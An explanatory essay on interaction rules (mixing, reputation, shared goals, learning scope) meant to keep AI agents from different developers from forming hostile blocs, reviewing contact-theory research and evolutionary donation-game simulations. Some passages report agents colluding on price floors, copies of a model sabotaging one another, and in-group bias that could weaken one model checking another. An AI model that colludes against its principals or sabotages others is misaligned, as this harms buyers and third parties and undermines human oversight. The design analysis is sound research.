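# Designing interaction rules that keep AI agents from splitting into hostile groups

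## What a split into hostile groups would mean for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions over many steps for a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents from different developers increasingly work, trade and negotiate with one another, and somebody chooses the rules that set who may deal with whom, what a finished job pays and what is recorded. The wrong rules might help to produce a hostile bloc, a set of agents that favour one another and harm outsiders, or withhold help from them, because they are outsiders. Social psychologists, evolutionary game theorists and AI researchers have each studied which rules keep groups on workable terms, and their answers conflict.

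In a hypothetical wholesale market for office paper, half the firms trade through AI agents from one developer, Alder, and half through agents from another, Birch. Each developer's agents run on its own model family (a group of models that share a name and a line of training, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini). A pallet costs the seller 80 and is worth 120 to the buyer. For some months the agents trade at about 100, so the buyer and seller each gain about 20 on a sale. Then Alder agents begin to refuse offers at 100 from Birch agents while accepting the same offers from other Alder agents, and Birch agents start favoring other Birch agents in the same way. Each refused sale loses the two firms a combined gain of 40, even though the firms have no quarrel with each other.

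The market is hypothetical, but parts of it already exist. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes agents that already negotiate supplier contracts and process purchases. For *Project Deal*, Anthropic ran a week-long classified-ads marketplace for its San Francisco staff to see how close the world is to markets where agents represent both buyer and seller.

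### Four things that are easy to confuse

Suppose an Alder agent gives other Alder agents a discount of 5 but still charges Birch agents the usual 100. This is in-group favoritism, which means giving more to members of one's own group than to others. It need not involve any wish to harm. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* distinguishes a preference for one's own group from a belief that helping its members will benefit the helper, either because they will help in return or because others will think well of the helper. The distinction matters for design because better information can correct a belief but may not change a preference.

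Out-group hostility means treating members of another group worse than their own conduct warrants, including harming them even when doing so also harms oneself. The refusals at 100 count as hostility because the agent gives up 20 of its principal's money to avoid a Birch partner. An agent can prudently refuse a Birch agent that has twice delivered damp paper, but it is being hostile if it extends that refusal to all Birch agents.

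Two agents competing for the last pallet are only rivals. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of two personal assistants that try to book the same accommodation for the same date. One gives way in return for payment from the other. Their conflict has nothing to do with which group either belongs to, and a second free room would resolve it.

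A rule that makes agents friendlier is not necessarily safe, because agents that get on well can also collude, which means cooperating in ways that harm their principals or third parties. If Alder and Birch sellers agree that nobody will sell below 115, buyers pay more. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents each had to maximise their own profit. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on price floors by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

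A company can also shut agents out by policy. Mousicos (2026) points out in *Agentic AI* that retailers may not want shopping agents on their sites at all. No change in how agents treat each other would alter that.

An auditor of the paper market can test whether the label matters by swapping the family name on an otherwise identical offer, but telling favouritism from hostility also requires an offer with no label. If Alder agents accept 80% of unlabelled offers, 95% of Alder offers and 80% of Birch offers, they favour their own. If they accept 80%, 80% and 40% respectively, they are hostile to Birch. The baseline also needs checking, because those with no side can come to treat each other as a group. *In-group favouritism and out-group discrimination in naturally occurring groups*, which studied supporters of a Red camp, a Yellow camp and neither, found that the neutrals gave the two camps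 similar shares (9% and 11%) but gave more to fellow neutrals.

### Five levers

An interaction structure is the set of rules under which agents deal with one another. It has five levers, and the operator of the paper market could move any of them:

- Who meets whom. The mixing rate is the share of an agent's dealings that are with members of other groups. Random matching between two equal halves gives a rate of about one half, and free choice of partner could let it drift towards zero.
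- What is at stake. A refused sale may cost 20 or the whole contract, and the payment may depend on one agent's result or on a result that both sides share.
- What each side knows of the other. An agent may see its partner's model family, its principal, its past deliveries, or nothing.
- What the system records. An individual record holds one agent's own past conduct. A group reputation is a single standing that all members share, whatever each of them did, so that one cheat in the Birch family lowers the standing of every Birch agent.
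- Whose behaviour agents copy. Copying happens when a developer retrains on successful transcripts, or when an operator borrows a prompt that earned well. The learning scope is narrow if agents copy only from their own group and wide if they copy from the whole population.

None of this requires access to a model's internals, which is much of its appeal. Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that building well-behaved models one at a time is not enough, because safety will depend on the world that agents share. Standards such as Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol are already forming part of that world, and Tomašev and colleagues count them among the signs of a new economic layer.

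### The donation game, reputation and indirect reciprocity

The donation game reduces a market to one decision: whether a donor pays a cost c to give someone else a larger benefit b. If b = 10 and c = 7, each gift adds 3 to the total. When two agents take turns as donor, each ends with 3 if both give and 0 if neither does. If only one gives, the giver ends with −7 and the other with 10. Refusing therefore leaves an agent 7 better off whatever its partner does, though two refusers do worse than two givers. If the population splits so that every agent helps only its own group, and the mixing rate is m, average earnings per pair of turns fall from 3 to 3(1 − m), which is 1.8 at a mixing rate of 0.4. Once the population has split, earnings rise as m falls, so each group gains by withdrawing further from the other.

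Reputation can change whether helping benefits the donor. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* describes how other members of the population watch what the donor does and update the donor's standing according to a social norm. The simplest scheme is Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's "image score", which *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes. An agent gains a point each time it helps and loses one each time it refuses, and agents help only those with a positive score. Because the score doesn't depend on whom the donor refused, agents that enforce the norm by refusing to help a known cheat lose a point, just as the cheat did.

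Indirect reciprocity means helping someone because of how they have treated others. For example, A sees B help C, and A then helps B. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* notes that no two individuals need to meet twice. This suits a market of many thousands of agents. Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski tested indirect reciprocity with Swiss students in eight groups of ten. Everyone played under a pseudonym, and donors could see the receiver's earlier choices. Giving cost the donor 2 francs and brought the receiver 4. The students gave more often to those who had given before.

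How reliable the records must be depends on how much a donor gives up by helping. Suppose helping takes 7 from the donor, and the next donor learns of a refusal with probability q and then withholds a gift worth 10 from the agent that refused. Refusing saves 7 and loses 10q on average, so it stops being worthwhile once q passes 0.7. If helping took only 1, the threshold would be 0.1. This is the most optimistic version of the calculation, since it assumes that donors reliably help those in good standing. In the simulations of *A Dominant Social Comparison Heuristic Unites Alternative Mechanisms*, cooperation under image scoring survived only while the cost-to-benefit ratio (c/b) was at most 0.25, and image scoring is known to do poorly at 0.5. A ratio of 0.7 is therefore a hard test, and rules that pass it deserve more credit than rules that work at low ratios.

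### How little it takes to make a group

The Alder agents in the paper market had no grievance to begin with, and experiments on people suggest that they might not need one to discriminate. In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) tried to find the least that would make people favour their own group. In the first series, according to Age of the Sage's *Intergroup Discrimination Experiments*, 64 schoolboys in Bristol estimated the number of dots on a screen. The experimenters told some boys that they were "overestimators" or "underestimators" and others that they were accurate or inaccurate, but actually sorted them at random. Each boy then worked alone through a booklet, dividing money between pairs of other boys identified only by code number and group. He never awarded money to himself, so he could not profit by favouring his group.

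The booklets were designed so that different motives would lead to different choices. Suppose one page lets a boy give 19 points to a member of his own group and 25 to an outsider, or 13 to each, or 7 and 1. Choosing 19 and 25 gives the most to his own group and also the most to the two recipients combined. Choosing 13 each treats them equally. Only someone who cares about being ahead would choose 7 and 1, which gives his own group 12 fewer points than the first option but puts it 6 ahead of the other group. In the second series, the total given to both groups had no significant effect on the boys' choices, and their own group's profit had some effect. The clearest effect came from trying to make the difference between the groups as large as possible, even when that meant fewer points for their own group.

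Tajfel and Turner (1979) stress in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* that fairness also influenced the boys' choices, so beating the other group was not their only aim. In a later experiment, researchers told participants that they had been assigned to groups by chance, and the participants still favored their own group. Tajfel and Turner attribute this to a wish to think well of one's own group. They distinguish this "social" competition, which needs only a comparison, from "realistic" competition, which needs incompatible goals. In the paper market, competing for the last pallet would be realistic, while refusing a good offer to stay ahead of Birch would be social.

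Critics have long suspected that participants discriminated because the set-up hinted that they should. Tajfel and Turner reply that participants' reports afterwards showed no shared idea of how to behave, and that such a slight hint could work only if competition between groups were already very easy to trigger. This is a fair reply about the cause, but it does less to support the claim that such bias is everywhere. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) objects that the design removes merit, need, reciprocity and earlier contact, which people normally consider when they share. *Utilitarianism in minimal-group decision making is less common than equality-based morality* used simplified choices that included penalties as well as bonuses, and found equal division more common than maximising the total.

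The criticism is useful to designers of agent markets because a market can supply the missing information. A label is dangerous when there is no other information to go on. Researchers have begun to test whether a label alone also affects language models. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for example, varies only the model-family label that agents see.

### Why the question is open now

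Agents have worked with other agents mostly by calling them as tools, sending a request and getting back a result. Anthropic reports that agents struggle when they must treat each other as "distinct, long-lived peers" with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. They also lack safeguards that people rely on, since they "enter the market with no reputation to lose" and have no court to appeal to.

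*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible failures into three types. Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned one model on American rules for yielding to emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. Conflict is failure among agents whose goals differ, and the paper uses the term broadly for any outcome that could be improved for one party without loss to another. Its examples include tests in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution; even the best model kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins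 rose by 28% in markets with two competitors.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models improve, while conflict and collusion may get worse. A hostile bloc would involve both, since its members would collude with each other against outsiders. That makes it awkward to treat, because several AI safety methods depend on AI systems not cooperating with one another, as when one model checks another's work.

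As of early December 2026, there is no known case of deployed agents forming a lasting hostile bloc along developer lines. The closest real case is the group of OpenAI agents that banded together in July, which Morris (2026) calls a tribe in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, but those agents all came from one developer. Agents can also become hostile without splitting into groups. In Anthropic's tests, copies of one model sabotaged each other when their tasks were incompatible. The AI Village, a project that has run agents from several developers together for over a year and now has 27, has had many problems with trust. During a game with hidden saboteurs, a DeepSeek agent mistook GPT-5's badly indented code for a secret message, and the others voted GPT-5 out. But Kozobarich, describing the project in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World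 of Multi-Agent Systems)*, reports no blocs by developer. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that, in test settings, models' regard for one another concentrates within model families. This could contribute to such blocs, though the paper leaves open how far it would enable collusion.

There are four competing views on what the rules should be. The first, based on research with human groups, is that agents from different groups should work together as equals towards a shared goal, with the backing of whoever is in charge. The second is that agents should deal often with other groups. In evolutionary game theory, favouring one's own group stops being an advantage when enough interactions are with outsiders and successful behaviour spreads through the whole population. The third is that every agent should have its own visible record, so that partners can judge it by its conduct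 instead of its group label. Supporters of this view cite experiments on language-model agents, such as *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), which examines stakes, observed norms and reputation. The fourth is that agents' goals should be settled before they meet and contact limited to what the work requires. Its supporters argue that agents with incompatible instructions will fight however well the meeting is arranged.

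They disagree about whether more contact helps when goals clash or only creates more opportunities for sabotage, and about whether a good deal with one Birch agent changes how an Alder agent treats a Birch agent it has never met. Individual records are hard to rely on in practice because anyone who can copy or rename an agent can separate it from its history. For all four, it matters whether agents would divide by developer name in the first place.

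## The case for well-structured contact: evidence from human groups

The idea that hostile groups will get on better if they meet under the right conditions comes from research on racial segregation in the United States. After the US Merchant Marine began to desegregate, the more voyages white seamen had made with black sailors, the more positive their attitudes towards black people were. In 1951 Deutsch and Collins compared two public housing projects in Newark, which put black and white tenants in separate buildings, with two in New York City, which assigned flats without regard to race or tenants' preferences. White women in the New York projects thought more highly of their black neighbours and supported mixed housing more than those in Newark. Pettigrew and Tropp (2006), in *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory*, regard the housing studies as the strongest evidence of that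 period. One strength of the Deutsch and Collins study is that the New York tenants had not picked their neighbours.

Hundreds of studies have now tested the theory, all of them on people. Most find that contact helps, but the estimated benefit has shrunk as methods have improved.

### Allport's four conditions

The social psychologist Gordon Allport gave contact theory its best-known form in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). He expected contact to reduce prejudice when the groups had equal status in the situation, shared a goal, cooperated to reach it, and had the support of authorities, law or custom. He warned that with casual contact, "the more contact the more trouble" (quoted in Paluck, Green and Green, 2019, *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*).

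Equal status matters because much of the contact between groups has been between superiors and inferiors. A family that knows members of another group only as its servants sees them every day, and each meeting confirms the ranking. Allport asked only for equality within the situation, so two people on a work crew can meet the condition even if one is much richer.

A common goal gives each side a reason to want the other to do well. The two sides must also cooperate, because people can share a goal and still get in each other's way, as when two salespeople want their firm to hit its target but fight over every customer. If they have to do the work together, each finds out whether the other is reliable. Support from authorities matters partly because anyone who befriends the other side may get into trouble with their own, and an official rule gives them an excuse. Such a rule also brings in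 people who would never have volunteered.

### From contact to less prejudice

Early supporters thought contact worked by teaching people about each other. In the mid-twentieth century, the American Human Relations Movement held "Brotherhood Dinners" each February so that members of different groups could find out how similar they were. Later researchers put more weight on feelings. On their account, people are often anxious about dealing with another group, and the anxiety fades once a few encounters have gone well. Being calmer lets them pay attention to what the other person wants and how that person sees things. Once they have sympathised with one member of the group, they find it harder to think badly of the rest.

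Pettigrew and Tropp (2008), in *How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?*, used 54 studies that had measured knowledge, anxiety or empathy to estimate how much of contact's effect on prejudice works through each. For anxiety, they multiplied the link between contact and anxiety (−0.29) by the link between anxiety and prejudice among people with the same amount of contact (0.31). The product, −0.09, is about 31% of the whole association between contact and prejudice in those samples. The same calculation gives about 30% for empathy and 6% for knowledge. These shares can't be added together, because people who are less anxious also tend to be more empathetic. In nine samples with data on both, anxiety and empathy together accounted for roughly half of the association.

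Pettigrew and Tropp suggest that anxiety may have to fall before empathy and knowledge can have much effect. They also accept that their figures cannot establish causes. Someone who was never prejudiced would probably have more contact, less anxiety and more empathy, without any of these having caused the others. Even so, the results give little support to the Brotherhood Dinners, because learning facts about another group seems to change attitudes only slightly.

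### What happened to the effect as the methods tightened

The 2006 paper is a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 515 studies, with 713 separate samples and about 250,000 people in 38 countries. In 94% of the samples, people with more contact were less prejudiced. The mean correlation was about −0.21, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. Psychologists would usually call that small to medium.

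Such a correlation could arise even if contact changed nobody, because tolerant people seek out other groups and prejudiced people avoid them. Only 5% of the studies were true experiments, which rule this out by assigning contact at random. Pettigrew and Tropp therefore compared samples by how much choice people had about contact. If self-selection explained the result, the correlation should have been weakest where people had no choice, but it was strongest there, at −0.28, compared with −0.22 where they had a free choice. Studies without choice also tended to be better designed, and once the analysis allowed for quality, choice made no difference. In the true experiments, the correlation was −0.34. Self-selection happens, but it doesn't look like the main explanation.

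Publication bias is harder to dismiss. If researchers don't publish disappointing results, the published record will overstate the effect. Reassuringly, Pettigrew and Tropp found 119 unpublished samples in which the correlation was slightly stronger than in the published ones (−0.24 against −0.21). However, one of their statistical tests indicated that many small studies with weak results were missing, and after correcting for them, the overall relationship was not significant. Among samples with strong control groups, a weaker correlation of about −0.11 remained after the correction.

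Paluck and colleagues then asked how much of this research could guide a policy-maker. They kept only studies that had assigned contact at random and measured the results at least a day after it began. Out of hundreds, 27 qualified. Nearly all found a benefit, and prejudice fell by an average of 0.39 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group of 100 past about 15 of the others. The benefit was only 0.25 for prejudice against racial, ethnic, religious and immigrant groups, and much larger for prejudice against disabled people. Bigger studies also found smaller effects, as you would expect if small, unsuccessful studies had gone unpublished. In the three studies whose researchers had committed to an analysis plan in advance, the average was 0.016, which is practically zero. Three studies are too few to be conclusive, but these were among the most careful.

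*Reducing Prejudice* (Clochard, 2026) has the largest collection of experiments so far, covering 61 papers, 209 outcomes and more than 30,000 people. All the experiments assigned face-to-face contact at random. The average effect is 0.29 standard deviations, or 0.15 in registered studies. Clochard finds an excess of results just past the threshold for statistical significance, which suggests that some researchers chose analyses that gave significant results. Correcting for this, or for publication bias, reduces the average effect but doesn't eliminate it.

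Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, avoided much of the problem by starting from the registries where researchers post their plans before running an experiment. Lowe found results for 41 of the 53 suitable experiments. These 41 had 39,623 participants, and Lowe counted only the outcomes that the researchers had named in advance as the main ones. Contact alone improved relations by 0.08 standard deviations, and programmes that combined contact with something else, such as training, improved them by 0.13.

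| Review | What it pooled | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies, mostly surveys and field studies | 0.43 (converted from the correlation) |
| Paluck and colleagues | 27 randomised studies with delayed outcomes | 0.39 |
| Clochard | 61 papers on randomised, face-to-face contact | 0.29 |
| Lowe | 41 pre-registered experiments | 0.08 for contact alone |

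An effect of 0.08 would raise the share of people who do something from 50% to 54%. Lowe compares the 0.08 with the 0.39 above and with 0.22 in an earlier version of Clochard's review. Registration and the choice of outcomes each explain part of the gap. For the 13 experiments in both Lowe's review and that earlier version, Lowe's method gives 0.04 and Clochard's gave 0.12.

Seven of Lowe's experiments took place online, and in most of them supporters of rival political parties exchanged text messages. Their effects were about 0.25 standard deviations larger than those of face-to-face contact. Lowe suggests that meeting by text may cause less anxiety, but participants in these more artificial settings may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

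Critics have also complained that the studies follow people for too short a time and rarely involve adults. In the 2019 review, no experiment on racial or ethnic prejudice included anyone over 25. This has improved. In about half of Lowe's 41 experiments, the average participant was over 25, and 30 of the experiments measured results after a delay. But long follow-ups are still uncommon. Of the 209 outcomes in Clochard's collection, researchers measured 117 during or immediately after the contact and only 44 after more than a month.

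Lowe's figure is the safest guide for planning a new programme, because registration prevents the usual ways of inflating a result. It implies a small but real average benefit, and Lowe expects roughly one programme in four to have no benefit or to do harm. Supporters can fairly argue that a small benefit is worth having when it costs almost nothing. Changing seating plans in schools, for instance, could reach millions of children, and Lowe thinks that even an effect of 0.05 would justify it.

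### Whether the four conditions do any work

In the 2006 data, programmes designed around Allport's conditions did better than other contact (−0.29 against −0.20). But contact without those conditions was still associated with less prejudice, and Pettigrew and Tropp concluded that the conditions help without being essential. They could not separate the effects of the individual conditions. Among the 134 samples from designed programmes, those with common goals, cooperation or equal status did no better than those without. Programmes with only the backing of authorities did as well as those that met two or more conditions.

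More recent comparisons offer less support for Allport's theory. Lowe finds slightly smaller effects in the 14 face-to-face experiments that met all four conditions. Two of the experiments in that review took place in the Norwegian army, where recruits of equal rank shared rooms and worked together through eight weeks of boot camp, a very close fit with the theory. Living with ethnic minorities improved recruits' opinion of immigrants' work ethic, but not their view of whether immigrants made Norway a better place to live. Men who shared rooms with women had more egalitarian attitudes afterwards, but the difference had disappeared six months later. In Clochard's data, programmes with stronger common goals had smaller effects.

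However, comparing programmes is a poor way to test the conditions, because organisers nearly always try to meet them, leaving few programmes without them to compare. Clochard had members of the public rate, from 0 to 100, how well each experiment met each condition. The averages lay between 60 and 69, and no experiment met any condition completely. The odd result for common goals may also reflect publication bias, since researchers whose programme lacked a common goal may have written it up only if the effect was large.

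A better test is to vary one condition at random and keep the rest of the programme the same. Lowe describes several experiments that did this. In one, at a factory in West Bengal, Ghosh placed Hindu workers in all-Hindu teams or in teams with Muslims. Some teams had assembly-line tasks that required constant coordination, while members of other teams could work mostly separately. Mixing tended to improve the Hindus' attitudes only on the tasks that required coordination, which were also the only tasks where it reduced productivity.

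Greene and colleagues paired supporters of rival parties in Mexico for ten minutes of trivia questions and discussion. They gave some pairs equal status by telling them that both partners' answers would count equally towards the reward, and told the other pairs that only one partner's answers would count. People in both kinds of pair behaved more tolerantly straight afterwards, but the effect lasted only among those with equal status. Lowe's experiment with cricket teams in India found that playing on the same side helped, while playing against each other did not. Equal status and cooperation therefore seem to help when researchers isolate them, but they don't guarantee a large effect.

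### Rich and poor pupils in Delhi

Two field experiments show in unusual detail what happened to the people involved, which averages hide. In 2007 the government of Delhi began to enforce a neglected clause in the leases of private schools built on cheap public land. The schools had to give 20% of their places, free of charge, to children from households with incomes under 100,000 rupees a year (about $2,000), and teach them in the same classrooms as everyone else. The order applied only to new admissions, so within a school only the younger year groups had poor classmates. A few elite schools were exempt, and a few others complied a year late.

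Rao (2019), in *Familiarity Does Not Breed Contempt*, used these differences to estimate how having poor classmates affected rich pupils, with data on 2,362 pupils in 17 schools. About a quarter of rich pupils would normally give up two weekend afternoons to help a charity, and having poor classmates raised this by 13 percentage points. When dividing money with an anonymous child at another school, rich pupils with poor classmates gave 44% more than other rich pupils did if the child was poor, and 24% more if the child was rich. This suggests they had become more generous in general as well as kinder to the poor.

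Rao also tested whether rich pupils would accept a lower chance of winning prize money to avoid a poor teammate. After sprints showed who was fast, each rich pupil chose either a faster poor child or a slower rich one as a teammate for a relay race. Only 6% chose the slower rich child when the prize was 500 rupees, about a month's pocket money for the older pupils, but almost a third did when it was 50 rupees. Past experience of poor classmates reduced discrimination by 12 percentage points. In this setting, contact and higher stakes both reduced discrimination, and an operator can change either.

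The study's most informative evidence comes from ten schools that put pupils into small study groups by alphabetical order of first name, so a rich child's chance of working with a poor one depended on whose name came next on the register. Having a poor study partner accounted for 70% of the increase in rich pupils' willingness to go on a play date with poor children, and for 38% of the increase in generosity. In schools that formed groups in other ways, having a poor child's name next to theirs on the register made no difference to rich pupils. This suggests that the effects came from personal contact rather than from other things that might have changed in mixed classrooms, such as lessons about poverty.

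The study is still a natural experiment, with only four schools in the exempt group, and Clochard leaves it out of the meta-analysis because it lacked random assignment. The subjects were children in grades 2 to 5. The rich pupils' English scores fell somewhat, while their Hindi and maths scores did not change.

### Christians and Muslims in Kaduna

Kaduna, in northern Nigeria, is a much harder case. An official inquiry counted 1,295 deaths in four days of rioting between Christians and Muslims in 2000, and the two groups now live largely on opposite sides of a river. Scacco and Warren (2018), in *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?*, sampled 849 men aged 18 to 25 from the city's poorest and most riot-prone neighbourhoods. They randomly chose 549 to be offered a free computer course and kept the other 300 as a comparison group. They then randomly assigned about a third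 of the students to classes of their own religion and the rest to mixed classes. Each student shared a laptop with one partner for four hours a week over sixteen weeks.

The course met Allport's conditions about as well as a real programme could, and the students liked it. By the end, 69% said they knew their partner very well, and 92% had been in touch with him since it finished. Yet four to six weeks later, men from mixed classes were just as likely as the others to agree with negative stereotypes of the other religion. The study was large enough to have detected an effect the size Pettigrew and Tropp reported. Knowledge, anxiety and empathy hardly changed either, which at least fits the theory that contact reduces prejudice by changing them.

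Men from mixed classes did behave differently, discriminating less against the other religion than men from single-religion classes. Scacco and Warren measured this with two games. In the first, each man divided 100 naira (about 50 US cents) between himself and another participant, whose first name revealed his religion. In the second, which they designed to resemble rioting, a man could gain 10 naira for every 50-naira note of another participant's money that he chose to destroy.

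Most of this gap came from the single-religion classes, whose members discriminated more than the 300 men who never took the course. Men from mixed classes treated people of the other religion about as well as the men outside the course did. Sixteen weeks of friendly cooperation with their own side seems to have made the men in single-religion classes discriminate more. Without the comparison group, the researchers would have credited the gap to contact and missed the harm done by separation.

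It is hard to say why contact improved matters in Delhi but only prevented harm in Kaduna. The Delhi pupils had shared a classroom since they were about four, whereas the men in Kaduna had at most 64 hours together. The pupils were also much younger, and they had not lived through deadly violence between neighbours, as the men had.

### What the view would recommend for agents

None of these researchers offers advice about AI agents, so anything their view implies for contact between agents is an inference. The nearest application, *GroupEnvoy* (2026), restates Allport's conditions and describes a chatbot that speaks for a human out-group to people who cannot easily meet its members. But agents can show the kind of bias that contact is meant to reduce. The language-model agents in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) favoured their own group when they had little more than labels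 to go on.

In the paper market, the operator could give Alder and Birch agents joint jobs, such as combining the deliveries of several small firms into one lorry. A fixed rule would choose the pairs, as the alphabet did in Delhi, because agents free to choose might stick to their own family. Each of Allport's conditions then has a fairly direct translation:

- Equal status would mean the same permissions for both agents, with neither able to overrule the other or use it as a mere tool.
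- For a common goal, the operator would pay both principals out of the saving that the two agents make together.
- Cooperation would require splitting the job so that neither can finish alone. One agent might hold the delivery addresses and the other the warehouse stock.
- As the authority, the operator would state in the market's rules that agents must work with other families, and would penalise refusals based on a label alone. The principals would put the same thing in their agents' instructions.

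The goal has to be one that customers share. If the operator paid Alder and Birch sellers out of their joint profits, the arrangement could satisfy all four conditions but would also give them a reason to fix prices.

The Kaduna study also suggests a risk in teams made up of a single family. An operator might let Alder agents work only with one another for months, perhaps because they coordinate more smoothly. If the agents responded as the men in the single-religion classes did, they would treat Birch agents worse afterward, even though no Birch agent had done anything.

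A trial should copy the design in Kaduna, with some agents in mixed teams, some in single-family teams and some doing no team work. The operator would count how many fair offers each group accepts from the other family, since what the agents write about that family may not match what they do. If contact changed agents as much as it changes people in Lowe's review, and agents kept what they learned from one job to the next, a family that had accepted 50% of the other's offers would accept 54%. At a combined gain of 40 a sale, the four extra sales in every hundred offers would add 160. The operator would have to weigh that against any output lost in the joint jobs, because in Ghosh's factory the tasks that improved attitudes were the ones on which mixed teams produced less.

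## The case for frequent dealings across groups: evolutionary games

Contact researchers explain their results through feelings such as anxiety and sympathy, but evolutionary game theorists leave feelings out. They ask which behaviour brings the highest payoff under a given set of rules, assume that agents copy whoever does best, and work out which behaviours become common. They argue for frequent dealings across groups on the grounds that an agent that depends on outsiders lowers its own payoff by treating them badly.

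The argument from evolutionary games doesn't depend on psychology, so it might apply to software more easily than contact theory does. But it holds only if outsiders can find out how a particular agent has behaved. In models where they can't, more mixing makes cooperation harder to sustain.

### A population that can learn prejudice

Whitaker, Colombo and Rand (2018), in *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups*, simulated 100 simple agents playing the donation game with a cost-to-benefit ratio (c/b) of 0.7, so a gift worth 10 to the recipient costs the donor 7. Every agent has a fixed trait, which could stand for a nationality or, in the paper market, for a developer. It also has a prejudice level, α, of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which can change when it copies another agent. Most simulations have five traits, each shared by 20 agents.

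An agent's in-group consists of the agents that share both its trait and its exact level of prejudice. All others are outsiders. This definition reflects the idea that people can band together over a shared attitude to outsiders, as nationalists do.

Each agent has two reputations, both visible to all the others and ranging from −5 to +5. Its universal reputation is the one it would have if nobody were prejudiced, and its in-group reputation follows the standards of its own group. A donor compares its own in-group reputation with the recipient's in-group reputation or, if the recipient is an outsider, with the recipient's universal reputation multiplied by (1 − α). Each agent also has a rule for whether to help recipients that rank above it, level with it or below it. The rule that took over in the simulations was to help recipients that rank level with the donor or above it, and refuse the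 rest.

Suppose an Alder agent with α = 0.5 scores 3 on both reputations and meets a Birch agent with a universal reputation of 4. Without prejudice it would help, because 4 is more than 3. With prejudice the 4 counts as 2, so it refuses and saves 7. A donor that refuses loses a point of reputation unless the recipient ranks below it. The Alder agent's own group discounts the Birch agent in the same way, so it treats the refusal as justified and the agent's in-group reputation stays at 3. The agent's universal reputation falls to 2, because it is updated using the undiscounted 4. If the agent had helped, both reputations would have risen to 4. Whether prejudice benefits the agent overall therefore depends on how much it needs outsiders.

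At α = 1, every outsider counts as 0 whatever it has done, so full prejudice in this model means ignoring outsiders' individual records. The formula pulls bad reputations up towards zero as well as good ones down, which oddly makes prejudiced donors more lenient than unprejudiced ones towards outsiders with bad reputations. For example, a donor with α = 0.5 treats an outsider's score of −4 as −2.

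A generation lasts 5,000 games. Each agent then has a 10% chance of replacing its strategy with a copy of another agent's, and high earners are the most likely to be copied. The agent copies from its own group with probability P and from the whole population otherwise, so a higher P means a narrower learning scope. Each part of the copied strategy has a 1% chance of mutating. S is the share of an agent's dealings that are with its own group. Most simulations ran for 50,000 generations, and the results are averages of ten runs.

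### What agents did when they could choose, and when they couldn't

In one experiment, S and P also evolved. No agent was prejudiced at the start, but within 10,000 generations agents dealt mostly with their own group, copied mostly from it, and discounted outsiders. Cooperation rose too, but agents kept it within their own group. Mutation had produced a few prejudiced agents, which did better because they avoided giving to outsiders that might never help them in return. As these agents spread, unprejudiced agents made more gifts that nobody returned, so they earned less and fewer agents copied them. If agents behave like these, an operator who lets them choose their own partners can't count on a high mixing rate to last.

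An operator could also fix S and P, as Whitaker and colleagues did in their other simulations. Average prejudice stayed low only when the in-group share of dealings was below about 0.2. With P at 0.9, an in-group share of 0.8 let prejudiced groups grow from a handful of mutants, while a share of 0.1 produced unprejudiced groups that also cooperated more. Even a share of 0.4 let prejudice take hold. Agents that get most of their help from outsiders need a good universal reputation, which they can't earn by refusing to help outsiders.

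Widening the learning scope lowered average prejudice at every mixing rate, even when agents dealt mainly with their own group. Agents that copy from everywhere can pick up the strategies of successful unprejudiced agents in other groups. But widening the scope was less dependable than mixing. With an in-group share of at least 0.2 and P at 0.3 or 0.5, the standard deviation of prejudice was between 0.3 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. With P at 0.9, it was below 0.2. Highly prejudiced agents continued to appear occasionally because wide copying can also spread a bad strategy.

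Very different rules could produce the same amount of cooperation. Each of these combinations gave a total cooperation level of about 0.7:

| In-group share of dealings (S) | Chance of copying from own group (P) | Average prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.1 |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 to 0.7 |

(One sentence in the paper treats a high P as learning from outsiders, but the paper defines P as the chance of copying from the in-group.)

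An operator who watched only the volume of trade couldn't tell a market with almost no prejudice from one that had split into closed groups. Raising the mixing rate tended to lower cooperation along with prejudice, except where mixing was very high and learning was fairly wide. So an operator who moved a divided market from 10% mixing to 50% might lose trade and still have considerable prejudice.

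### Reversing prejudice, and the size of groups

Prejudice was much harder to reverse than to prevent. Whitaker and colleagues started with 100 fully prejudiced agents and varied the number of traits. More traits meant less prejudice by the end. With only one trait, the first few unprejudiced agents all share an in-group, so every outsider they meet is prejudiced and won't help them. With several traits, unprejudiced agents can be outsiders to one another and still help each other. But the extra traits only reduced prejudice with an in-group share of 0.1, when 90% of dealings were with outsiders.

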